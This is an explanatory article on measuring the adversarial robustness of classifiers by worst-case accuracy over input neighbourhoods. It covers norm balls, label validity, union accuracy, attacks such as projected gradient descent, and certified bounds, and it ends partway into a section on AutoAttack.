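# Worst-case accuracy over neighbourhoods of inputs as a measure of robustness, and its limits beyond one held-out set

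## Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

Worst-case accuracy measures how robust a machine-learning model is, meaning how reliably it stays correct when an input changes in ways that should not change the answer. An evaluator groups each test input with similar inputs, such as slightly altered copies of a photograph or rewordings of a question, and gives credit only if the model is right on all of them. Average accuracy, the more common score, gives credit whenever the model is right on the original test input.

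A model's average and worst-case accuracy can differ widely. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues tested thirty language models in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). TNLG v2, from Microsoft and NVIDIA, had the third-highest standard accuracy on the question-answering data set NarrativeQA, at 72.6%. Its accuracy fell to 38.9% when they counted the worst result over a set of changes to the input, such as typos.

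### What a held-out score estimates

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Developers start with labelled examples, which are inputs paired with their correct labels, and split them into three sets. They fit the model to the training set, use the dev set (or validation set) to choose between models or settings, and keep the test set for the final score. The dev and test sets are both called held-out sets because the model never trains on them. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

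Developers hold examples out of training because a model could memorise every training example with its label, score 100% on them and have learned nothing that applies to a new one. They keep a dev set separate from the test set because choosing between settings also inflates scores. If a developer tries fifty settings and keeps whichever does best on a held-out set, part of the winner's lead is luck with those particular examples, so its score there is too high. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, therefore advises using the test set only once. Raschka adds that a biased estimate can be good enough for choosing between models. Three models with accuracies of 75%, 70% and 65% keep their order if every estimate is ten points too low, but a developer who published the winner's estimate of 65% would be giving a wrong figure.

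For a model $f$ and test examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, the score is

$$\text{average accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

The evaluator wants to know the probability that $f$ is right on a fresh example. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions under which the score estimates that probability: the test examples had no influence on the model, they are independent draws from one fixed distribution over inputs and labels, and there are enough of them. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia use Hoeffding's inequality to show how many are enough. The chance that the score misses the true probability by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, where $n$ is the number of test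 examples. With 10,000 examples, the chance of missing by more than two percentage points is below one in a thousand. With 1,000 examples, the bound is about 0.9, which is too weak to guarantee much.

All of this holds for a single distribution. Each test example is drawn from some source, and as the test set grows, the share that the model gets right approaches the probability of a right answer on that source alone. A million daylight photographs give a very precise estimate of accuracy on daylight photographs but no estimate of accuracy at night. Duke University's *Validation and Testing*, a set of lecture slides, explicitly assumes that the training, validation and test data and the data that the model meets later all come from one joint distribution. When later inputs come from a different source from the training data, researchers call the change distribution shift.

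An evaluator learns little about rare failures from an average, even when the test inputs come from the right source. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out that a model with a low expected loss can do arbitrarily badly on any particular input. Drawing more samples is a poor remedy. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have slightly under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure. Someone who searches for the failure may find it much sooner, which is the main practical argument for measuring worst-case accuracy.

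### The worst-case score

Let $N(x)$ be the neighbourhood of $x$: the set of inputs that the evaluator counts as near $x$, including $x$ itself. A perturbation is a change that turns $x$ into another member of $N(x)$. Then

$$\text{worst-case accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{x' \in N(x_i)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') \text{ is correct}].$$

Worst-case accuracy on an input is the minimum score over its neighbourhood, where each member scores 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if not. A single error therefore makes the result 0, however many other members the model gets right.

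Worst-case accuracy cannot exceed average accuracy. Since $x_i$ belongs to $N(x_i)$, the minimum over $N(x_i)$ is at most the value at $x_i$, and adding these inequalities over all test inputs and dividing by $n$ gives the result. The two scores are equal exactly when every test input the model gets right stays right throughout its neighbourhood. The proof requires $x$ to belong to its own neighbourhood. An evaluator who scored only the rewordings of a question, and left out a badly phrased original, could get a "worst case" above the average accuracy. Enlarging the neighbourhoods can lower worst-case accuracy but never raise it, so a worst-case figure means little until the evaluator has stated $N$.

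Many papers express the measure using a loss, a number that is higher for worse outputs. Carlini and colleagues, for instance, take the highest loss within the allowed distance of each example and average it over the examples. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, this average is one minus worst-case accuracy.

Worst-case accuracy is still an average over test inputs, each of which contributes a 0 or a 1. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies unchanged, provided that the evaluator has found the true minimum for each input. The restriction to one source also still applies. A high worst-case score on daylight photographs is evidence about the neighbourhoods of other daylight photographs, and taking the minimum over each neighbourhood does not extend that evidence to photographs taken at night.

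The measure grew out of work on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model makes a mistake. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term for deep networks and found a misclassified near-copy of every image they tried. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients to search for inputs that evade a classifier in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper that appeared online in 2017. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used the phrase "worst-case perturbations" and reported error rates on perturbed digits of 89.4% for an ordinary network and 17.9% after adversarial training, which means training on perturbed inputs chosen to raise the model's loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial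 Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) generalised this into the objective of minimising the average over examples of the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause, and traced its form back to Abraham Wald's work in statistics. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) defined both classification error and robust classification error, which is the probability that some allowed perturbation leads to a wrong label. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, classified about 87% of unaltered test images and 47% of attacked ones correctly. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) object to histories that begin with deep networks, since researchers were already fooling linear spam filters in 2004 by changing a few words. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026)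 still credits the first empirical observation to Szegedy's group.

### Where to average and where to take the minimum

Suppose a test set holds ten questions, each in five versions, the original and four rewordings. Model A fails every version of two questions and gets every version of the other eight right. Model B gets all ten originals right but fails one rewording of each question. Three of B's failures are on the first rewording, three on the second, two on the third and two on the fourth.

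| Way of combining the fifty results | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all fifty versions right | 80% | 80% |
| Average accuracy on the ten originals | 80% | 100% |
| Lowest accuracy on any one version of the test set | 80% | 70% |
| Worst-case accuracy | 80% | 0% |

An evaluator would prefer B based on the originals alone, but A based on the worst case. Biggio and Roli illustrate the same reversal with two hypothetical classifiers, where the one that is more accurate without an attack becomes the less accurate one as the perturbations grow. Every row uses the same fifty results and differs only in how they are combined. The evaluator has to choose how to combine results at three levels: within a neighbourhood, across test inputs and across data sets.

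The top row of the table uses the mean within each neighbourhood, which is the right figure for a user who asks each question once, in a wording picked at random. For that user, A and B are equally good. The bottom row uses the minimum, which suits a setting where somebody may keep rewording a question until the model fails. In that setting, B can be made to fail on every question. Despite its 0%, B is better than A for a user who puts all five versions of each question to the model and takes the majority answer. That user would get all ten questions right with B and eight with A.

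Evaluators do use both rules. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, define robust accuracy for small pixel changes as the share of images that the model gets right under all allowed perturbations. For blemishes that can arise naturally they average the results instead, since no attacker is there to pick the worst one. For real networks the difference between random and chosen changes can be enormous. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Changes found by search, with roughly a sixteenth of the noise's spread, brought accuracy to 0%. (The zero is there by construction, as the search continued until the network erred. What is surprising is how little change it took.)

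Computing worst-case accuracy also requires taking the minimum separately for each input before averaging over inputs. The third row of the table averages over all ten questions in each version first and then takes the minimum, so it is not a worst-case accuracy, although it looks like one. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, found the same mistake in papers that list a model's error rate under several attacks and then quote the highest. An attack is a search procedure that looks for a member of the neighbourhood on which the model errs. Suppose there are two test inputs and two attacks, each of which fools the model on a different input. Each attack has an error rate of 50%, so the highest listed rate is also 50%, yet the model fails on both inputs if the attacker can choose an attack for each input. With $n$ inputs and $n$ attacks arranged in this way, the highest listed error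 rate is $1/n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows, while the true rate is 100%.

Worst-case accuracy is still averaged across test inputs. Taking the minimum there too would give 0% to A, B and every other model that fails anywhere in the test set, so the scores would be useless for ranking them. Uesato and colleagues do define a worst-case risk of this kind, as the highest loss over every input that the source can produce. This is arguably what one would want to know before using a model where one catastrophic error is unacceptable. But it can't be measured in practice, because a naive search of the input space can take time exponential in the number of dimensions, and the searcher would need to know the correct answers in advance. Uesato and colleagues treat the neighbourhood version as a substitute, and acknowledge that it can establish robustness only at a fixed set of points.

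With several data sets, an evaluator who reports the minimum over them must also choose whether to use average or worst-case accuracies. If the ten questions are split into two sets of five, with both of A's failures in the second, A scores 100% on the first set and 60% on the second, for a mean of 80% and a minimum of 60%. These figures are the same for originals and worst cases, because A never fails a rewording of a question whose original it gets right. B scores 100% on the originals of both sets and 0% in the worst case on both. B therefore has the higher minimum if the evaluator uses average accuracies (100% against 60%), but A does if the evaluator uses worst-case accuracies (60% against 0%). The term "worst case" is ambiguous unless an author specifies which of these minimums is meant.

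The minimum over data sets also depends on how the questions are divided into sets. If each set had contained one of A's failures, both scores, and so the minimum, would have been 80% with the same model. The plain mean of the set scores also depends on the division when the sets differ in size. If A's two failures formed their own set, the set scores would be 100% and 0% and their plain mean 50%, although A still gets eight questions in ten right. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest average accuracy among named groups of examples, depends on the grouping in the same way.

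### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

Empirical robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after a stated attack. Because attacks can miss failures, this share is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy; the share of inputs proved to be classified correctly over their whole neighbourhoods is a lower bound. Papers about attacks often report an attack success rate, which usually counts only the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, since the others are already misclassified. Subtracting this rate from 100% therefore usually doesn't give robust accuracy, because the two measures have different denominators.

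Take 100 test inputs of which the model gets 80 right, and an attack that makes it fail on 20 of those 80. The success rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%. Robust accuracy is 60 out of 100. If the attacker tries every input that was correct at the start, and the rest count as wrong throughout, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{average accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}).$$

Comparing models by attack success rate alone can mislead, because it leaves out the first factor, average accuracy. A model with an average accuracy of 50% and an attack success rate of 10% has a robust accuracy of 45%. Another, with 90% and 40%, has a robust accuracy of 54%, so it is right on more inputs after the attack even though its attack success rate is four times as high. In the ten-question example, an attack that tries all four rewordings has a success rate of 0% against A, even though A gets two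 questions wrong in every wording.

Authors also disagree on what counts as a success. Carlini and colleagues note that papers often, but not always, require the model to classify the original input correctly, and that some accept any altered input that the model labels differently from the original. In the example with 100 inputs, dividing by all of them gives a success rate of 20%, and also counting the model's initial mistakes as successes gives 40%. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) divides by the whole test set but compares the model's label for each nearby input with its prediction for the original input, instead of with the true label. Under that rule, a model that gives the same wrong answer throughout a neighbourhood counts as robust there, so A would be robust on all ten questions if its wrong answers agree across versions.

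## Which inputs count as near, and which label they keep

The formula for worst-case accuracy does not specify which inputs belong to $N(x)$ or the correct label for each. By convention, most research on image classifiers uses a small ball around the test image and assumes that every image in the ball has the same label as the test image. That assumption is false for a noticeable share of images, and a model that does well in one ball can do very badly in another.

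### Norm balls

A photograph in CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so to a classifier it is a list of 3,072 numbers. Image files store each number as one of 256 levels, from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. A perturbation $\delta$ is then a list of 3,072 changes, and there are four common ways to measure its size:

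- $\ell_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.
- $\ell_2$ is the ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- $\ell_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes, $\sum_i |\delta_i|$.
- $\ell_0$ is the number of values that change at all, by however much. Some evaluators count changed pixels instead.

The ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$ contains every valid image $x + \delta$ where $\delta$ has size at most $\varepsilon$. The usual $\ell_\infty$ radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. At this radius, all 3,072 colour values in an image may change at once, each by up to 8 levels in either direction, or about 3% of the full range.

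Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, list the standard radii for three of these distances. These radii constrain an attacker differently, as simple arithmetic shows.

| Distance | Standard radius for CIFAR-10 | Largest change to one value alone | Largest equal change to all 3,072 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 8/255 | 8 levels | 8 levels |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.5 | 127 levels | 2.3 levels |
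| $\ell_1$ | 12 | 255 levels | 1 level |

None of these balls contains another. Changing a single value from 0 to 255 keeps the input inside the $\ell_1$ ball but takes it outside the other two. Adding 8 to every value keeps the input inside the $\ell_\infty$ ball, but the change has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.7 and an $\ell_1$ norm of about 96, far above the radii of 0.5 and 12.

The distance must be measured from the original image. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes an attack that broke this rule. Another group had reported that their attack cut accuracy to nearly zero on a defence that Fort had helped to design. Their code ran for up to 20 rounds and applied the 8/255 limit to the change from the previous round's output, so the total change could reach 160/255. The group acknowledged the mistake.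 With the limit enforced correctly, Fort's preliminary accuracy figure was above 20% on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, although this was for a stronger version of the defence.

### Neighbourhoods that are not balls

Many harmless changes lie far outside all of these balls. Moving a photograph of a zebra one pixel to the left can change the values along the edge of every stripe by 200 levels, but the photograph still obviously shows a zebra. For geometric changes, evaluators therefore define the neighbourhood by an operation and a limit, such as every rotation of up to ten degrees.

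*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), a leaderboard for models that face several kinds of attack, describes a range of ways to alter a picture. An affine warp, specified by six numbers, shifts, rotates, scales or shears the whole picture. An attack called StAdv gives every pixel its own small displacement, with a penalty that keeps the displacements smooth, and ReColor changes colours in a similar way. Changing each pixel separately does much more damage than applying one warp or one shift of hue to the whole picture, so Dai and colleagues leave the whole-picture changes out of their ranking.

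Corruptions imitate accidents such as sensor noise, motion blur, fog and heavy JPEG compression. Here the neighbourhood is usually a short list, with each type of corruption at five severities, so the evaluator can run the model on all of it.

Text has no equivalent of changing a pixel by 8 levels, since swapping one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. One common neighbourhood uses synonym substitution. The evaluator lists permitted replacements for each word, and $N(x)$ contains every sentence that some combination of them produces. A 20-word sentence with five replacements per word has $6^{20}$ versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion. Whether they all keep their label depends on the list. "Inexpensive" is a fair synonym for "cheap", but substituting it in a review that calls the acting cheap removes the criticism. Careful researchers ask people to check the perturbed sentences.

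### Attackers and accidents

The evaluator should choose the neighbourhood based on what can happen to the model once it is in use. Dai and colleagues describe this as a game in which the environment fixes the set of changes that can occur, and the developer trains the model knowing all, some or none of them. In their example of a developer who knows none, the developer prepares for invisible changes, but the attacker sticks a patch on the picture.

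If there is an attacker, the set should include every input the attacker can produce, however unlikely it would be by chance. Those inputs depend on the attack. Someone who tampers with scanned ballots may need changes that election staff will not notice, which makes a small $\ell_\infty$ ball reasonable. Tape on a road sign does not have to go unnoticed, so the attacker can change a few pixels by any amount and leave the rest alone, which is closer to an $\ell_0$ ball.

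Some changes to an input, such as fog in a camera image, happen by accident and are not chosen by an attacker. Fog changes nearly all the values by a lot, so it is large in every norm and falls outside a small ball. For accidental changes, the set should hold the conditions that the model will encounter, because a good score in a small ball can't be assumed to cover them. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), which studies large changes that keep the label, calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes carries over to large ones. Croce and colleagues similarly warn that the norm balls and corruptions in their own leaderboard may not represent all realistic threats, so a high score does not guarantee safety in use.

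### Does the label stay the same?

Nobody relabels the altered images. The evaluator reuses the test label $y_i$ throughout the neighbourhood and counts $f(x')$ as correct whenever it equals $y_i$. The resulting score equals worst-case accuracy only if $y_i$ is the right answer for every member of $N(x_i)$. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025), point out that such a score measures how stable a model's answers are, and that too much stability makes them wrong. If the ball around a photograph of a horse contains a picture that anyone would call a dog, a perfect classifier loses the point, and a model can earn it only by calling the dog a horse. (Contrast sets, in which people make small edits that usually do change the right answer, avoid this problem because each edited input gets its own label.)

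Whether people can see a change of 8/255 depends on the picture, though the convention is usually justified by saying they can't. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), changes to images of ballots were invisible up to 8/255 and noticeable at 16/255. In the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people easily noticed changes of 8/255. People may also misread the changed picture, not just notice the change. Fort showed a lecture audience two attacked images within 8/255, with a short list of classes to choose from, and they mostly took a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the model had. Two images are weak evidence, and Fort has an interest in showing that attacks on this defence succeed only by changing what people see.

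Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, provide much better evidence. They trained a network that set a record for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It classified 93.68% of the 10,000 test images correctly when they were unaltered, and 73.71% after AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 then classified the 2,629 attacked images that the network had got wrong, and marked their confidence in each answer as low or high.

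The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. For 39% of the invalid images (roughly 280), the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class. The others showed no clear object.

On average, the three people gave the original label for about 64% of the 2,629 images. Bartoldson and colleagues assume that people would get the remaining 7,371 right, since the network did. This gives an estimated human accuracy of 90.46% on the attacked test set. They also fitted curves to show how robust accuracy rises with network size and the amount and quality of training data. Those curves also level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation.

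Both estimates are rough. Only three people judged the images, all of whom helped write the paper, and some of these tiny photographs are hard to recognise even unaltered, so the attack does not explain every human mistake. But the assumption about the 7,371 images is generous, because the team aimed the attack at the network and nobody searched those balls for the picture that would most confuse a person. The true number of balls that contain a change of label could be higher than 727.

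The share of invalid images also depends on which model is attacked. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacked images fooled people more easily when the attacked network had been made robust. This makes sense because an attack on an ordinary network can stop after a change that wouldn't affect how a person labels the image, while a robust network often classifies the image correctly until it has started to look like something else. Invalid images therefore become a bigger problem as models become more robust.

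So 100% is the wrong target for this ball, because reaching it would require answers that people reject. A model that always agreed with people would fail on the 280 or so images where most people see another class, which caps its score at about 97%. If it also failed on the images that show no clear object, the cap would be about 93%. The record network scored well below both caps, and most of its failures (1,902 of 2,629) were on images that people could still recognise. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 invalid images, its score rose only to 79.49%, against an estimated 96.46% for people.

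One recommendation is to remove invalid images from the benchmark. That would be reasonable if the list of invalid images stayed the same, but the list comes from attacking one network. Attacking another network would produce different images, and people would have to check those too.

### Distances that respect labels

Another reply is that the neighbourhood has the wrong shape. An $\ell_\infty$ ball has the same size and shape around every image, even though some directions lead towards another class and others don't. Muthukumar and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a rose hip and four changes to it, each with an $\ell_\infty$ size of 240/255. The photograph is still recognisable as a rose hip after adding noise, motion blur or stronger colours, but the fourth change turns it into something else. Any $\ell_\infty$ ball around the photograph that is large enough to include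 the first three changes also includes the fourth.

Their alternative, projected displacement, uses training images to estimate which directions are dangerous. Take an image $x$ and a training image $\tilde{x}$ from another class. Going far enough from $x$ towards $\tilde{x}$ must change the label, so that direction is unsafe. Measure how far the perturbation $\delta$ goes in that direction, and divide by half the distance to $\tilde{x}$. Then do the same for 50 representative images from each of the other classes and keep the largest result:

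$$d(x, \delta) = \max_{\tilde{x}} \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u \rangle, 0)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \tilde{x} - x \rVert_2}, \qquad u = \frac{\tilde{x} - x}{\lVert \tilde{x} - x \rVert_2}.$$

A value of 1 means that $\delta$ goes halfway towards some image of another class. Even large random noise gets a low value, because in thousands of dimensions it is nearly at right angles to any direction chosen in advance.

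Muthukumar and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this distance never puts a change of label inside the neighbourhood. The ideal version considers every unsafe direction and divides by the exact distance to the first change of the true label in that direction. Any perturbation that changes the label points in an unsafe direction and is at least as long as that distance, so its value is at least 1. The neighbourhood contains only perturbations with values below 1, so a perfect classifier scores 100% on it. However, anyone who knew all those distances would already have a perfect classifier. The practical version, which uses 50 images per class and a factor of one half, has no such guarantee.

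They tested the practical version on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared 150 corruptions (30 types at five severities), which they assume preserve the label, with perturbations that replace one photograph with another of a different class. Many of the corruptions were as large in $\ell_\infty$ as the replacements, so no $\ell_\infty$ radius could separate them. A threshold on projected displacement included most of the corruptions and excluded the replacements. A threshold on DreamSim did the same. DreamSim is a distance computed by a neural network and tuned on human judgements of similarity, but attackers can also make networks of this kind give wrong outputs.

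This test is fairly easy because it changes the label in the crudest way, by swapping in a different photograph. The misleading CIFAR-10 images, by contrast, changed class within 8/255. The experiment includes no images like these, so it is unclear whether projected displacement would exclude them.

Muthukumar and colleagues also re-scored six robust ImageNet models, keeping the $\ell_\infty$ limit at 16/255 and adding a limit on projected displacement. Every score rose by 7 to 13 points. The top model went from 25% to 32%, and the last went from 4% to 17%, which moved it above the model that had been fifth. A variant that ignores changes to the background gave nearly the same scores, presumably because the attacks mostly alter the object itself. True worst-case accuracy could not have fallen, since the new neighbourhood lies inside the old one. Some of the gain may also come from a weaker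 search. The team ran AutoAttack in the full $\ell_\infty$ ball and then moved the results into the smaller set, and they acknowledge that attacks designed for the smaller set often give lower scores.

I think label-aware distances answer the objection in principle. They replace a ball that is known to be wrong, but nobody has yet checked the new neighbourhood closely.

### Robust in one ball, fragile in another

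Scionis and colleagues measured the empirical robust accuracy of 20 CIFAR-10 models under each norm at the standard radii, using 1,000 images and a large pool of attacks. Five of the models show the pattern.

| Norm used in adversarial training | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| $\ell_2$ | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| $\ell_1$ | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
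| $\ell_0$ | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ together | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |

The first row is typical. Twelve of the 20 models were trained against $\ell_\infty$ alone, and one of them scored 0% under all three norms. The other eleven lost between 36 and 59 points, 51 on average, when the attacker switched from $\ell_\infty$ to $\ell_1$, but ten of them did better under $\ell_2$ than under $\ell_\infty$. Scionis and colleagues suggest distinguishing dense perturbations, which change the whole image slightly, from sparse ones, which change a few places a lot. Training on dense perturbations may leave a model vulnerable to sparse ones.

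Training against all three norms did not guarantee the broadest robustness either. The $\ell_2$ model in the table outperforms the jointly trained one in every column. An evaluator therefore cannot infer a model's robustness under several norms from the norms used to train it. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of joint training.

### The worst case over several neighbourhoods

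An evaluator who expects several kinds of change can merge their neighbourhoods into one:

$$N(x) = N_1(x) \cup N_2(x) \cup \dots \cup N_m(x).$$

The model then gets credit for an input only if it is right on every member of every $N_j(x)$. Researchers call this score union accuracy. *S2O* (2026) notes that it cannot exceed the lowest accuracy under any single norm. It can be much lower, because the model may fail on different images under different norms. From the table's figures alone, the $\ell_2$ model's union accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 43.6%. The lower limit is 0% because the model's three failure rates add up to more than 100%. Finding the exact value requires the results for each image.

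Published union accuracies are low. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports 18.23% on CIFAR-100, against 15.86% and 15.21% for two earlier methods. The same model scores 28.40% under $\ell_1$ alone, so also requiring correct predictions under the other two norms lowers its accuracy by just over ten points. On ImageNet-100 its union accuracy is 39.65%.

Some older figures were probably too high. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), Maini, Wong and Kolter reported 47.0% union accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a model trained against all three norms. The jointly trained model in the table also comes from Maini's group, and its union accuracy is at most 36.0%. The gap of 11 points arose mainly because the later attacks were better at finding failures. The $\ell_\infty$ radii differ too little to explain much of it (0.03 in 2019, and 8/255, or 0.031, in 2026).

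*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports results for ten CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench $\ell_\infty$ leaderboard. Compared with accuracy under $\ell_\infty$, accuracy averaged over several norms was 12.3 points lower, and accuracy under the worst norm was 23.5 points lower. The abstract describes 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but according to the results section that gap is 11.2 points.

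Talluri's figures are hard to check directly because the paper has no table of accuracies by norm. It lists three attacks for $\ell_\infty$, two for $\ell_2$ and only one for $\ell_1$, the norm under which the models did worst, with $\ell_1$ radii of 1 to 10. In independent data from Scionis and colleagues, the mean drop for the eleven $\ell_\infty$-trained models is 15.7 points for the average over three norms and 51.2 points for the worst norm. So Talluri is right about the direction, but 23.5 points probably understates the loss at the standard radii. Using a single $\ell_1$ attack and smaller $\ell_1$ balls would both make the measured loss smaller. The drop in union accuracy must be at least 51.2 points, because that figure averages over images before taking the minimum over norms.

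The norm with the lowest accuracy depends on the radii as well as on the model. With a small enough $\ell_1$ ball, $\ell_1$ would be the easiest norm for every model. Dai and colleagues raise the related objection that one very hard attack can determine the whole union accuracy, even if no model could withstand it. In MultiRobustBench they therefore divide a model's accuracy under each attack by the accuracy of a small network trained against that attack alone, and multiply by 100. They tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The best average ratio was 67.76, but the best worst-case ratio was 3.30. The three models with the highest worst-case ratios came fourth, fifth and sixth on the average, and had the lowest accuracies on unaltered images.

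These ratios set upper limits on accuracy. A specialist cannot score above 100%, so a ratio of 3.30 means an accuracy of at most 3.3%. A program that labelled every CIFAR-10 image "cat" would score 10% under any attack, because its answer never changes. All 16 models scored below 10% against their worst attack.

That result is striking, but some of the attacks may unfairly change an image's correct label. The $\ell_\infty$ attacks in MultiRobustBench go up to a radius of 0.1, or about 25 levels per colour value, which is three times the radius at which Bartoldson and colleagues found 727 invalid images. Dividing by a specialist's accuracy helps, since the specialist faces the same problem, but nobody has had people check the images that the strongest attacks produce.

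## Finding the worst input: attacks and proofs

An evaluator can run a model on every photograph in a short list of corrupted ones, but the usual ball around a CIFAR-10 photograph contains far too many images to test them all. Each of the 3,072 colour values can move by up to 8 levels in either direction, which gives up to 17 possible levels per value and up to $17^{3072}$ images, a number with 3,780 digits.

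Croce and colleagues point out that computing the minimum exactly is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, so no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as networks grow. Evaluators therefore bound the minimum instead, using attacks for the upper bound and proofs for the lower bound.

### Certified, worst-case and empirical robust accuracy

For each test input $x_i$, define three numbers:

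- $c_i$ is 1 if someone has proved that the model is right on all of $N(x_i)$, and 0 otherwise.
- $w_i$ is 1 if the model really is right on all of $N(x_i)$, and 0 otherwise.
- $e_i$ is 1 if the model is right on $x_i$ and on every input that the attack produced, and 0 otherwise.

A valid proof can exist only where the model really is right, so $c_i \le w_i$. An attack produces only some members of $N(x_i)$, and a model that is right on all members is right on those, so $w_i \le e_i$. Averaging over the test set gives

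$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{worst-case accuracy} \;\le\; \text{empirical robust accuracy}.$$

The second inequality can fail if the attack leaves the neighbourhood, as the faulty code that Fort corrected did.

Anyone can check a successful attack by running the model on the input it found, but a failed attack does not prove that the model is robust, because a better attack might succeed.

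The two bounds are occasionally close. RobustBench lists a five-layer CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an empirical robust accuracy of 32.64%. Its worst-case accuracy lies between these figures, which leaves only 40 of the 10,000 test images undecided. For most networks the lower bound is much looser. Croce and colleagues don't measure it for their leaderboard, because proofs often underestimate robustness badly, especially when the developer did not train the network with proofs in mind.

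### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack on image classifiers is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It requires full access to the network, because it uses the gradient of the loss: for each colour value, how quickly the loss would rise or fall if that value increased. With a radius of 8/255, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Start from a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
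3. Move every colour value by a fixed step, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Move any value that is now more than 8 levels from the original back to the 8-level limit, and any value outside the range from 0 to 255 back inside it. This is the projection.
5. Return to step 2 until the steps run out, then check whether the model's label is wrong.

In symbols, each round updates the perturbation $\delta$ by

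$$\delta^{t} = \text{proj}\left(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha \,\text{sign}\left(\nabla L(f(x + \delta^{t-1}), y)\right)\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $L$ is the loss and $\text{proj}$ is the projection. The attacker uses only the sign of the gradient because, in an $\ell_\infty$ ball, changing one value does not use up another value's allowance. There is no reason to move some values less than others. (The word "descent" is there because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.)

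Bartoldson and colleagues perturbed their training images in ten steps of 2/255. Together these can move a value by 20 levels, enough to cross the ball's full width of 16 levels. They used 40 steps for most of their evaluations, and they note that accuracy under that attack tends to be about one point higher than under AutoAttack, which takes much more computation.

PGD can stop at a local maximum, where every small move lowers the loss even though the loss is higher elsewhere in the ball. Attackers therefore restart it from several random points. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images, and the runs ended at many different places with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would find much higher losses.

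A gradient-based attack may still miss the input in the ball with the highest loss. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example from a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They ran PGD for 200 steps from each of ten starting points, and the network correctly classified the worst image they found as an eight. An exhaustive search of the same ball then found an image that the network classified as a two.

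### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Researchers can also choose PGD's settings badly, and they have little incentive to choose them well when testing their own defences. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many inflated scores to the fixed step size and the usual loss.

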